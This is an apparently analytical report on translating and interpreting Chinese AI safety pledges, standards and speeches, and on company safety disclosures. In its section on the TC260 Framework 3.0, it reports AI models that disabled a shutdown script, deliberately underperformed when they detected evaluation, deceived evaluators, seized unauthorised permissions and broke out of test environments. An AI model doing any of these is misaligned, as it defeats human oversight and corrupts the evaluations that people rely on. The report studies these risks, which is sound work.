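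The 2025 English title could also mislead someone comparing it with the December 2024 pledge. Both Chinese titles use 安全承诺, but the English changed from "Safety Commitments" to "Security and Safety Commitments", which looks like a new emphasis on security. In the body, the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 English version tends to put "safety" before "security", and the 2025 version reverses the order. The Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both, so the order is not evidence of changed priorities.

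In the English version of the first commitment, signatories are to "establish specialized teams". The Chinese, 内部设有专业团队, is closer to "has a specialised team in-house". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the phrase could describe what a company already has or what it promises to set up.

CnAISDA's own name also changed in translation. In Chinese it is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association", puts safety before development and drops "research". AI Frontiers called "network" the more revealing word, because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions with no new agency behind it. But readers could confuse the literal translation with the separate "Chinese AI Safety Network" announced by the academic Zeng Yi, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes in its survey of Chinese bodies that resemble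 foreign AI safety institutes.

### Control, self-discipline and general AI

失控 (*shikong*) means "loss of control", but the word does not specify who has lost control of what. Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car or runaway prices as well as for an AI system that people can no longer stop. In TC260's Framework, the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control over AI. In a text about chatbots or online rumours, 失控 may only mean a faulty service or content that spreads too fast.

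可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", is harder to interpret. A safety researcher would expect a controllable model to accept correction and shut down when told to. In party documents, the word usually appears in phrases such as "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says this wording historically referred mainly to national security and China's sovereign control over AI. In that older sense, a model that behaved badly could still be "controllable" if China did not depend on foreigners for it. The meaning may be widening. After Xi's speech in July 2026, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", though the similar wording may not reflect shared aims.

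The official English version of CnAISDA's framework translates 自律 (*zilü*) in two ways in its opening paragraph, first as "self-regulation" and then as "self-discipline". "Self-regulation" suggests an industry body with rules and perhaps penalties, while "self-discipline" suggests that each company restrains itself. The Chinese text doesn't make this distinction, and the framework mentions no penalties, so "self-discipline" is the safer translation.

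通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) literally means "general-purpose AI", but it is also the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which often implies something much more advanced. A promise to manage the risks of 通用人工智能 could therefore apply to existing chatbots or only to a future system. Chinese laboratories tend to have a practical idea of AGI. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin found that they defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work", with no suggestion of a conscious or godlike machine.

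This tendency has exceptions. A draft paper on global AI governance by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba used the term as a synonym for 强人工智能, "strong AI", and described large language models as marking a leap towards it. But earlier in the same sentence, the paper referred more modestly to a possible shift from specialised to general AI, so even a single sentence can support two translations.

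Translators sometimes disagree about important terms. CAICT's safety benchmark of April 2024 had a category that *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translated as "appeals for rights" and ChinAI as "Appeal for power". An AI seeking power is a classic loss-of-control worry, while an AI asking for rights raises a different question. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) sound identical and share their first character, which may explain the disagreement, but only the original Chinese label can show which translation is correct.

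### Set political phrases

Chinese official texts reuse set phrases, and a fluent translation can make them look new. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025), calls on countries to uphold 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观, a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of security. It adds 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* repeats both phrases as the first of its principles for AI "safety" governance.

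The first formula comes from Chinese foreign policy and was in use long before chatbots. Its use shows that the drafters followed the official line, but it is little evidence of what they think about dangerous models. The opening of CnAISDA's pledge also uses a formula, 以高水平安全保障高质量发展, "use high-level security to safeguard high-quality development". The English version adds the word "measures", which makes a slogan look like something an outsider could inspect. When a familiar phrase appears, it is more useful to check whether the drafters altered it or followed it with a specific duty.

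### Shall, should and may

Chinese standards use 应 (*ying*) for requirements, 宜 (*yi*) for recommendations and 可 (*ke*) for permissions. These verbs correspond to "shall", "should" and "may" in the international drafting rules quoted in the Linux Foundation's *Definitions*. The current Chinese drafting rules, *Directives for standardization* (2020), apply to national, industry and local standards.

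The character 应 is easy to mistranslate in standards because in everyday Chinese it often means "should". In 2022, contributors to a Chinese typesetting guide from the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards, changed the sentences containing 应 to "should". One of them, Xue (2022), asked whether a colleague had meant "shall", which in internet standards is as strong as "must". The mistake does little harm in a typesetting guide, but translating 应 as "should" in an AI standard would turn a duty into advice.

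CSET's translation of the TC260 requirements uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A provider with a chat interface "shall" tell the public whom the service is suitable for and "should" also disclose which foundation model it uses. Under the next item, though, the provider "shall" give users summary information on its models and algorithms. A company that tells users nothing about its models therefore violates a requirement as well as ignoring a recommendation.

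A clause that uses "shall" can still require little. In the same document, providers "shall" pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* observed that the document sets no specific tests for those risks, and that a later draft of the national standard left them out. The word "shall" also doesn't make a voluntary standard legally binding, though the TC260 document matters in practice because companies submit assessments based on it when they file a service with the authorities.

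Translation can also obscure where a rule applies. The TC260 requirements cover services offered to the public 境内 (*jingnei*), which CSET translates as "within" the People's Republic and explains as inside the borders of mainland China. Translators often render its opposite, 境外 (*jingwai*), as "foreign", but the term includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A duty limited to services offered 境内 may not apply when a company sells access to the same model abroad.

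### Company names

A search for "DeepSeek" in AGORA's English copy of the December 2024 pledge finds nothing, because the company is listed as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd." DeepSeek's Chinese name is 深度求索 ("deep" and "seek"), which a translator who did not know the brand could reasonably have rendered as "DeepQuest". The rest of the name matches that of DeepSeek's Beijing company, 北京深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司, word for word. The China Media Project and Scott Singer's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) both name DeepSeek as a signatory. The identification is therefore about as certain as it can be without the Chinese signature list.

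By the same reasoning, "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" is 01.AI. The start-up's Chinese name, 零一万物, literally means "zero, one, ten thousand things", and "ten thousand things" is a traditional Chinese expression for "everything".

Other companies have different English names in different translations. MiniMax's registered name is 上海稀宇科技有限公司, which AGORA romanizes as "Shanghai Xiyu" and CSET translates as "Shanghai Glow-AI". Zhipu is "Beijing Zhipu Huazhang" in AGORA and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas" in CSET. CSET prints the Chinese beside both of its English names, which makes them easy to match.

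Large groups are also hard to track because they act through several legal entities. "Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd." signed the 2024 pledge, and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the TC260 requirements. A search for either full name will miss the other. Companies also rename themselves. CSET noted that one of the drafters, Hangzhou Yunlu Knows Technology, had become Hangzhou kOS Technology two months before the requirements came out.

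### Machine translation

Online translators and chatbots now produce readable English from Chinese policy documents, and they are very useful for finding the one clause on red-teaming in a long text. They are less reliable where the Chinese is ambiguous. For example, 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and a program usually doesn't indicate that both translations are possible. If it uses "safety" in one paragraph and "security" in the next, the reader sees a distinction that isn't in the Chinese. Literal translations such as "public product" and "DeepQuest" are also typical of machine translation, though people produce them too.

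Typing errors are another weakness. CSET's translation of the TC260 requirements gives the Chinese for "corpus safety", meaning the safety of training data, as 预料安全. The first two characters mean "expectation" and are evidently a slip for 语料, "corpus", which is pronounced the same except for the tone. A person who knows the subject can easily correct this, but a program may translate it as "expected safety". Automatic subtitles are riskier because the software has to choose between words that sound alike, such as the Chinese words for "rights" and "power".

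Readers can ask a chatbot to leave 安全, 应, 宜 and 可 untranslated in the English text and to list possible translations for each. They can then choose between the translations using the rest of the document as context. The chatbot's explanations may be wrong, so someone who reads Chinese should check anything important.

### A checking routine for readers without Chinese

1. Find the Chinese original and look at the title. 征求意见稿 means "draft for comment", so a final version may exist.
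2. Search the original for 安全 and note the word before it each time. Then read the document's list of risks before settling on "safety" or "security".
3. Compare two translations made separately, including the official one if it exists. Mark the places where they differ on a promise, a deadline or the scope.
4. In a standard, check whether the clause has 应, 宜 or 可. In a pledge, check that strong words such as "rigorously" have an equivalent in the Chinese.
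5. Search for companies by their Chinese names, using the short form first (深度求索 for DeepSeek) and then the full registered name.
6. Show the few doubtful phrases to someone who reads Chinese. Checking five phrases takes minutes, and people are more likely to agree to that than to a full translation.
7. Quote the key Chinese words beside the English and name the translator, so that others can check the choice.

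## What the wording of pledges and policies shows

Published wording is the easiest evidence to obtain about a Chinese commitment. Analysts compare pledges to judge what companies mean by them, and they read policy documents for hints of what the state will do next. A single text is of little use for either purpose unless analysts can compare it with something else, such as a foreign text it was modelled on, an earlier version or the events that followed.

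### The AIIA and Seoul pledges side by side

A month after the AIIA pledge came out, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compared it with the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Singer found many of the same promises, sometimes in identical language, and a few real differences.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
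| Red-teaming | Promised, to find severe threats | Promised before release, with general ability and commercial fields as priorities |
| Transparency | What models can do and where they fall short | The same, plus the company's safety measures |
| Internal organisation | Structures to keep frontier models secure | A responsible person and a specialised team |
| Risk thresholds | Red lines, and planned steps if a model crosses one | None, though each company sets its own "risk baselines" |
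| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Protection against poisoned data, encryption, monitoring and mock break-ins |
| Open source | No specific line | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The missing thresholds matter most. In the company policies that METR compared, a threshold is a level of capability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer would have to add protections. Outsiders can check whether a model has reached that level and whether the company then did what it had promised. They can't check a baseline that a company sets for itself unless the company publishes it.

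According to Singer, the gap exists because Beijing wants AI to lift growth and did not want to look as if it was overregulating again after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. That is plausible, but the resistance may equally have come from the companies, and the finished text doesn't show which side it came from.

CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to AI Frontiers. CAICT, a CnAISDA founder, therefore backed thresholds in a document for an international audience within about two months of organising a pledge for Chinese companies that had none. The international document did not oblige any developer to hold back a model.

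The clauses the Chinese drafters added mostly cover ordinary cybersecurity. The line on open source is more interesting because Chinese developers release so many open-weight models, but the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures entirely to the developers.

### Singer's inference and Colville's objection

Singer draws two conclusions from the resemblance. The more modest is that the Chinese drafters modelled their text on the Seoul commitments, and the evidence for this is good. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so at least some of them knew the idea. Singer also sees a pattern in which Beijing issues its own version of an international idea before joining the international effort. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on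 AI risks from a summit in Britain.

His bolder conclusion is that developers in the two countries are converging on the need for safeguards. He hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025 and publish safety frameworks. This has largely not happened, despite the similar wording of the pledges. The biggest Chinese developers have not signed the Seoul commitments, and none of the published policies that METR compared is Chinese. The large companies may have thought the domestic pledge was enough, or may have found it awkward to sign commitments started by two foreign governments.

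Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, agreed in July 2025 that the two pledges look alike but argued that the Chinese one means something different. His main evidence is the national standard on generative AI, which lists political content first among its risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA pledge contributed to that standard. Drafting had begun by February 2024, so they knew about it when they signed. Since the standard also requires red-teaming, Colville infers that signatories understand "safety and security" in the pledge as a party-led project in which political security comes first. He also asked three Chinese chatbots politically sensitive questions.

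Colville's argument works only if the companies mean the same thing by red-teaming in both documents. Their part in the standard proves that they know what the regulator wants, but they may have other aims too. A company can keep a bank of political questions to get its chatbot through the filing procedure while another team checks whether the model writes malware. Colville himself says that Chinese companies' internal benchmarks vary. He also notes that two scientists who worked on the standard had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer, which he takes as a sign that the standard reflects mainstream thinking. It could just as well mean that people familiar with the foreign debate helped to write Chinese rules.

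Singer's argument has the opposite weakness. He describes red-teaming in both pledges as a search for severe threats, but the AIIA clause does not include weapons among its priorities. It does not include political content either, so it fits neither man's reading very well. CnAISDA's July 2025 revision added a promise to assess abuse in "frontier fields", which slightly supports Singer's reading.

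The most useful evidence for settling this disagreement, which the pledge's wording can't resolve, would be the questions a signatory puts to its models before release. If nearly all of them concern Taiwan, Xinjiang and the party, Colville is right about that company. If the tests also cover pathogens, cyberattacks and attempts to escape control, and bad results can delay a launch, Singer is closer to right. Singer's view would get especially strong support if a company held back a politically harmless model because it was too good at hacking.

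The partial evidence so far supports Colville's view of ordinary practice. According to Concordia AI, CAICT reported in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This finding carries some weight because CAICT is the institute behind the AIIA pledge.

But his account may be becoming outdated. In a November 2026 column for the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, discussed a newer report on frontier AI risks, linked to the CAC and published that September. The report covers dangers ranging from attacks on power and transport to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and it calls for evaluations before deployment. Sacks agrees that party control is central to Chinese regulation and objects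 only to the idea that Beijing cares about nothing else. By her account, people in and around the regulator care about both party control and frontier AI risks, though this leaves open how much effort goes to each.

### Policy texts as forecasts

Analysts also search official documents for phrases that announce a future institution or rule. The record is mixed.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for an "AI safety supervision system". According to AI Frontiers, many observers took this as a sign that China would create an AI safety institute to test frontier models. CnAISDA followed seven months later, but Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that its founders did not appear to have set it up to test models independently.

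Part of the trouble was that "supervision system" can mean a set of rules and procedures as easily as an institute. On the first reading, the Plenum's call looks more accurate as a forecast. For example, Concordia AI reported that TC260 issued guidelines in September 2025 for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, and the policy on AI agents followed in May 2026. But the forecast deserves little credit, because so many outcomes would count as a "supervision system" that it could hardly have turned out wrong.

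The AI Law is a clearer failure, having progressed less in three years than the State Council's 2023 plan for it suggested. Later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 Concordia AI judged that the law was still under consideration but not an urgent priority. The Straits Times' version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its *research* into broader AI legislation.

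TC260's Framework has been a much better guide, although it is not binding. The committee published version 1.0 in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer reported that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The Framework's record is probably better because TC260 writes both the Framework and the standards, whereas the State Council can plan an AI law but the national legislature has to pass it.

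Industry pledges may also be an early sign of regulation. Singer cites 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). He writes that these laid the foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in March 2022 and January 2023.

By December 2026 there was no public sign of a binding rule based on the December 2024 pledge. The closest development was the work on agents. The AIIA signatories had promised to research the risks of agents, and The Standard reported that the May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as one of those risks. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. But neither Reuters nor Concordia AI links these measures to the pledge, and by 2026 agents had become important enough for regulators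 to act without one. It is too early to call Singer's idea wrong, though, because the earlier pledges took roughly two to three years to turn into rules.

Singer's two examples are also both successes. He doesn't count the AIIA pledges that led nowhere, so we can't tell how well the pledges predict regulation. Sacks suggests that domestic incidents are another predictor. She writes that Chinese rules often respond to events at home because the party needs to show that it listens to public demands. For example, taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless cabs caught the leadership's attention. If she is right, a chatbot scandal is a better sign of coming regulation than a signed pledge.

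### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has updated the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Because the issuer and the type of document stay the same, changes in wording are easier to interpret than differences between, say, a speech and a standard.

In version 1.0, TC260 treated loss of control as a future risk. It could not rule out that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the treatment of frontier risks as already "substantial" in that version. In version 2.0, the drafters added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and they made preventing loss of control one of their principles. They also proposed that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers have circuit breakers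 and "one-click control" ready for extreme situations, as Sheehan and Singer noted.

By 2026, the risks described in policy included things that had already happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the risks inherent in models, alongside false answers and injected instructions. It says a model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports: one model disabled the script that would have shut it down, another detected that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperformed, and others broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had warned of almost the same thing two weeks earlier, according to The Standard.

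The Framework also kept the long-term scenario. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves better at improving, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction outrun human control. The Framework also calls for work on shared norms against catastrophic AI risks. But the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says that although TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training, the Framework gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to keep watching that training.

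The wording on biological weapons changed greatly in 2025 with version 2.0. Version 1.0 already covered the danger that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs. Version 2.0 added that extremists might get dangerous knowledge from AI systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. It also proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. Sheehan and Singer called this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgement by the Chinese government that training a modern model involves such dual-use knowledge.

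The concern continued into 2026. A few days before version 3.0 came out, Concordia AI reported in a brief's headline that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. The Korean opinion piece *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, published by OhmyNews, claims that version 3.0 includes all the disaster risks that concern Americans. That claim is too broad to show how TC260 now treats biological risks.

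A word search that counted every "loss of control" as a reference to runaway AI would exaggerate how much TC260 had written about it. Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework also refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, which means dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people.

The treatment of open-weight models has been the least consistent. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. Its drafters warned that criminals could misuse the models and that flaws in a base model would spread to everything built on it. In version 3.0, they criticise open and closed models in the same paragraph. They say that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. They also say that closed models have opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit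 and users cannot adjust.

TC260 may have concluded that open and closed models both have serious weaknesses, which is true. This balance also suits the Chinese government, which promotes Chinese open models against closed American ones. The same chapter lists export controls by "individual countries" as a risk inherent in AI because they could cut off chips and software, though a foreign safety researcher would probably consider them a matter of trade policy.

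A new phrase in the Framework shows that drafters working under the CAC's guidance knew about a risk by a certain date and were allowed to name it. Inferring more is harder, partly because the drafters change between versions, so a new emphasis may reflect new drafters as much as a new policy. The national computer emergency response centre organised the writing of version 2.0, while Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC support centre for data and technology among those behind 3.0.

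New headings can also make old concerns look recent. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks, and that "derivative" risks such as damage to employment and ethics became prominent in 2.0. Geopolitechs describes 1.0 as having all three categories already. Either way, the 2024 text included the fear of AI competing with humans.

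Mentioning a risk also does not show that it is a priority. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and asked how the party ranks them. Two months later, CAICT ranked risks and put loss of control near the bottom. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said of the period before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026 that Chinese leaders had raised the subject for discussion but "haven't made up their mind".

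Omissions from a document are even weaker evidence. In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that mentions AI in connection with chemical weapons but not biological or nuclear ones. Chinese government bodies had discussed the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing was unconcerned about biology. Concordia AI suggested that the white paper mentions chemical weapons because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and probably wanted to publicize it.

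The intended audience also matters, because if the Framework is mainly diplomacy, its warnings are weaker evidence of what Chinese officials intend to do. All three versions have official English texts, and ETV Bharat reported that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited version 3.0 the day after its release when reporters asked about American warnings over AI. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for readers at home. TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at a United Nations meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. Wen's remarks on version 3.0 also suggest a domestic audience. He told CCTV that the Framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies.

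### Five readings of Xi's speech

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, his first appearance there in person. DigiChina's *Forum* on the event collected comments from five specialists, who mostly picked out different parts of his speech.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS focused on the term 失控, "loss of control". Xi had warned about it in January when discussing future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of the term for AI specifically. She did not conclude that he shares foreign safety researchers' worries. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in the age of AI. Arcesati thought it was still unclear whether Chinese leaders were concerned about alignment.

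Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group was struck by how prominently Xi discussed "inherent and secondary" risks in the speech, which also called for early warning. Leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it in a list. Lu connects the shift to the progress of Chinese models. When they lagged behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. In her view, now that the models are near the frontier, China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

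Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found it notable that Xi recommitted China to open-source AI when many people expected safety concerns to end it. She also expected tighter regulation, probably more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, read the speech as an appeal to developing countries and warned that people in Washington who dismissed such lines were not the intended audience. Sacks, who was in Shanghai, said officials used careful language that companies would interpret and might benefit from following.

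These readings are mostly compatible. Arcesati and Lu, however, both rely on the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which Arcesati suggests could indicate concern about flaws in model design. "Inherent" and "derivative" (衍生, which DigiChina translates as "secondary") were already categories in version 2.0 of TC260's Framework, so Xi's speechwriters may have used the regulator's vocabulary. In version 3.0, the inherent category includes badly labelled data and interrupted chip supplies as well as disobedient models. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Xi worries about misbehaving AI, and his explicit mention of loss of control is better evidence.

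Earlier speeches can also show whether a statement is new. Xi's statement in 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control" attracted attention abroad. Premier Li Qiang had made much the same point at the conference a year before, according to Concordia AI, so the new element was that the country's top leader had said it.

Official bodies also repeat what leaders say. Two months after the speech, TC260 wrote in the preface to version 3.0 that it was seeking answers to four "questions of the times" about AI. These are probably questions that Xi had raised in Shanghai, one of which was how to get along with thinking machines. If so, the speech and the preface are not independent signs of concern.

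Schaefer's reading is the easiest to test because she made predictions. In Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source*, she added that Beijing might put stronger controls on distributing model weights but would press its advantage in open source for as long as it could. She has been about right so far. By late October China had introduced new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI summed up as "not the end of open weight". It is still unclear whether the controls come from concern about unsafe models or from fear of losing valuable technology, a question Arcesati raised in July, when they were only a rumour. The conditions for approval should make this clearer. If a company must show safety tests before exporting a model, safety is at least part of the reason.

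## What companies disclose, and how outsiders score it

A company's own documents can show things that the wording of a pledge can't, such as whether the company tested a particular model and what it found. But the company chooses what to include and can leave out a bad result. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a useful comparison of these documents, and grades nine developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

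### Model cards and technical reports

Developers usually release a model with a model card (or system card), which describes its abilities, limits and safety tests, or with a technical report, which gives more detail on how they built it. The Institute's staff searched these documents for tests of dangerous capabilities in each company's flagship model.

They found nothing on biological and chemical weapons for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. They recorded that Z.ai had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final safety evaluations, but found no details of those evaluations. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of biological testing. One of them has 108 questions about laboratory protocols and includes the scores of 19 people with PhDs for comparison. That is enough detail for outsiders to debate whether the test is a good one, which they can't do for the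 three Chinese models or for the flagship model from Mistral, a French developer.

Z.ai's technical report does include one number relevant to cyber risk. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark when it assessed the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. The Institute's staff decided that Z.ai's score had nothing to do with risk assessment, which seems right about Z.ai's purpose, since developers may publish evidence of a dangerous ability simply because they are proud of it. The score is still worth noting because it is for a named model on a test that others can repeat.

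An empty entry can mean that a company ran no tests or that it ran them and kept the results private. DeepSeek has told the press that it tests its models throughout development, and nothing in the index contradicts that. The index shows only that DeepSeek had not published the tests by 3 June 2026, when the index's staff stopped collecting evidence.

Alibaba has been more open about its models' bad behaviour. The Institute's reviewers praised it for disclosing how prone its models are to misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. They also thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Companies have little reason to invent embarrassing facts about themselves, so admissions like these are more believable than general assurances.

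In some areas, the Chinese companies disclose as much as their American rivals. None of the three publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta don't publish theirs either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a detailed specification of how their models should behave.

Entries for the same company can refer to different models, so readers should check each one. The Institute looked at DeepSeek's V4 for dangerous capabilities but at V3.2 for system prompts, perhaps partly because V4 came out after the Institute had chosen its companies.

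Developers that sell shares also publish a prospectus, which can describe their internal organisation and the risks to their business. A prospectus carries more legal weight than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements. But companies want to warn investors about everything that might go wrong, so a paragraph on dangerous AI is weak evidence that a company tests for it.

### What 18 companies told CAICT

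In July 2025, seven months after the AIIA commitments came out, 18 companies disclosed how they were implementing them. CAICT's January 2026 research report on AI safety governance describes the disclosures and includes a picture of the website that hosts them. By then the pledge had 22 signatories, up from the original 17.

CAICT counted 43 practices across the 18 companies, including the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. That is an average of 2.4 per company, while the pledge has six parts. If every company reported at least one practice, at most five could have reported a separate practice for each part. The disclosures were probably patchy, although CAICT calls the practices "typical" and so may not have counted them all.

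The report does not name the 18 companies that made disclosures. Five companies joined after the first 17, so if all 18 were signatories and none had withdrawn, at least 13 of the original 17 must have taken part.

There is no sign that anyone checked whether the disclosures were true. In July 2025, CAICT announced that its next steps with signatories would include disclosure, testing and verification. Six months later, it still described such testing as future work and said one benefit would be to ensure that companies' disclosures were truthful. This suggests that CAICT had not yet verified them.

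CAICT is also close to the companies. In its report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance or support. It then presents practices at several of them as good examples, such as the AI safety governance bodies set up by Tencent and Alibaba, and China Mobile's internal guidelines on AI security risks. These examples are useful leads about internal rules, but CAICT wants the pledge to look successful.

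CAICT's choice of examples may be the most informative part of the report. CAICT uses Alibaba, whose compliance checks cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, to show how a company sets its basic limits. For deciding which frontier risks a company can accept, the example is OpenAI, and the report describes the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework.

CAICT's report is about Chinese industry practice, so it is surprising that it uses OpenAI's document as an example. CAICT had disclosures from 18 companies to draw on, some of which covered risk baselines. If one of them had set a clear limit on biological or cyber capabilities, it would have been the obvious example. CAICT may have known OpenAI's document better, but more likely the Chinese baselines were mostly about other things.

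The descriptions of safety teams are evidence that companies have written part of the pledge into their internal rules. The descriptions of red-teaming methods may show a little more than that, but CAICT's account of the disclosures includes no test results for any named model.

### Was DeepSeek missing from a "second round"?

The July 2025 disclosures are also part of a dispute about DeepSeek. In an October 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest, who also wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, called CnAISDA's July 2025 framework a "second round of commitments" and said DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. A reader objected that the framework was only a plan for follow-up work, so companies could not have signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek had just reported on how it had implemented the first pledge.

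It is undisputed that DeepSeek signed the first pledge, but unclear whether it signed the second document. According to that document's opening paragraph, the members of CnAISDA launched it, and those members are universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT's announcement names several institutions that presented the framework but no company that signed it. It does mention "signatory companies" (签署企业), but these may be the companies that had already signed the AIIA pledge.

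CAICT's later report supports the same conclusion. It gives the number of signatories to the AIIA pledge and the number of companies that had made disclosures, but no number for the July 2025 framework. If companies had signed up in a second round, CAICT would probably have said so there.

The evidence for a second round of company signatures is therefore weak. Elmgren, Singer and Guest may have had a list from the event or an interview, but they don't cite one. If nobody asked companies to sign, we can't infer DeepSeek's attitude to safety from its absence.

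The reader's account also has problems. The July 2025 framework mostly restates the first pledge, so it is hard to see as a work plan. The plan for disclosure and testing is in CAICT's announcement, which the reader may have confused with the framework.

The reader was right that companies made disclosures in July 2025, but CAICT's report doesn't name them, so DeepSeek's participation is less certain. DeepSeek probably took part, since at least 13 of the original 17 signatories seem to have done so. The reader also gave the address of CAICT's disclosure site, where an entry for DeepSeek would confirm that it took part.

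In a third version, the Future of Life Institute states in its grading sheets that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all "signed on" to the July 2025 framework. It links to what appears to be a repost of CAICT's announcement, which does not name any signatories. If this is a mistake, it had a small effect on the scores. The Institute says that companies without their own safety framework got some credit for signing commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

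Three published accounts of the July 2025 framework disagree about DeepSeek. According to one, DeepSeek did not join; according to another, there was nothing to sign; and according to the third, it signed. The published documents fit the second account best. An assessor can safely write that DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge and that its position on the July 2025 framework is unknown.

### Have Chinese companies kept the Seoul commitments?

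Elmgren, Singer and Guest's other claim, that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, holds up better, at least for the part outsiders can check. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, two years after signing, Z.ai still had not published the safety framework it had promised. METR's list shows the same for 01.AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have not signed, so the commitments do not apply to them.

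The Institute's reviewers credited Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models that it uses internally. A company can do part of what it promised in Seoul without publishing a framework, though outsiders then have very little to assess. Like Z.ai, Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework.

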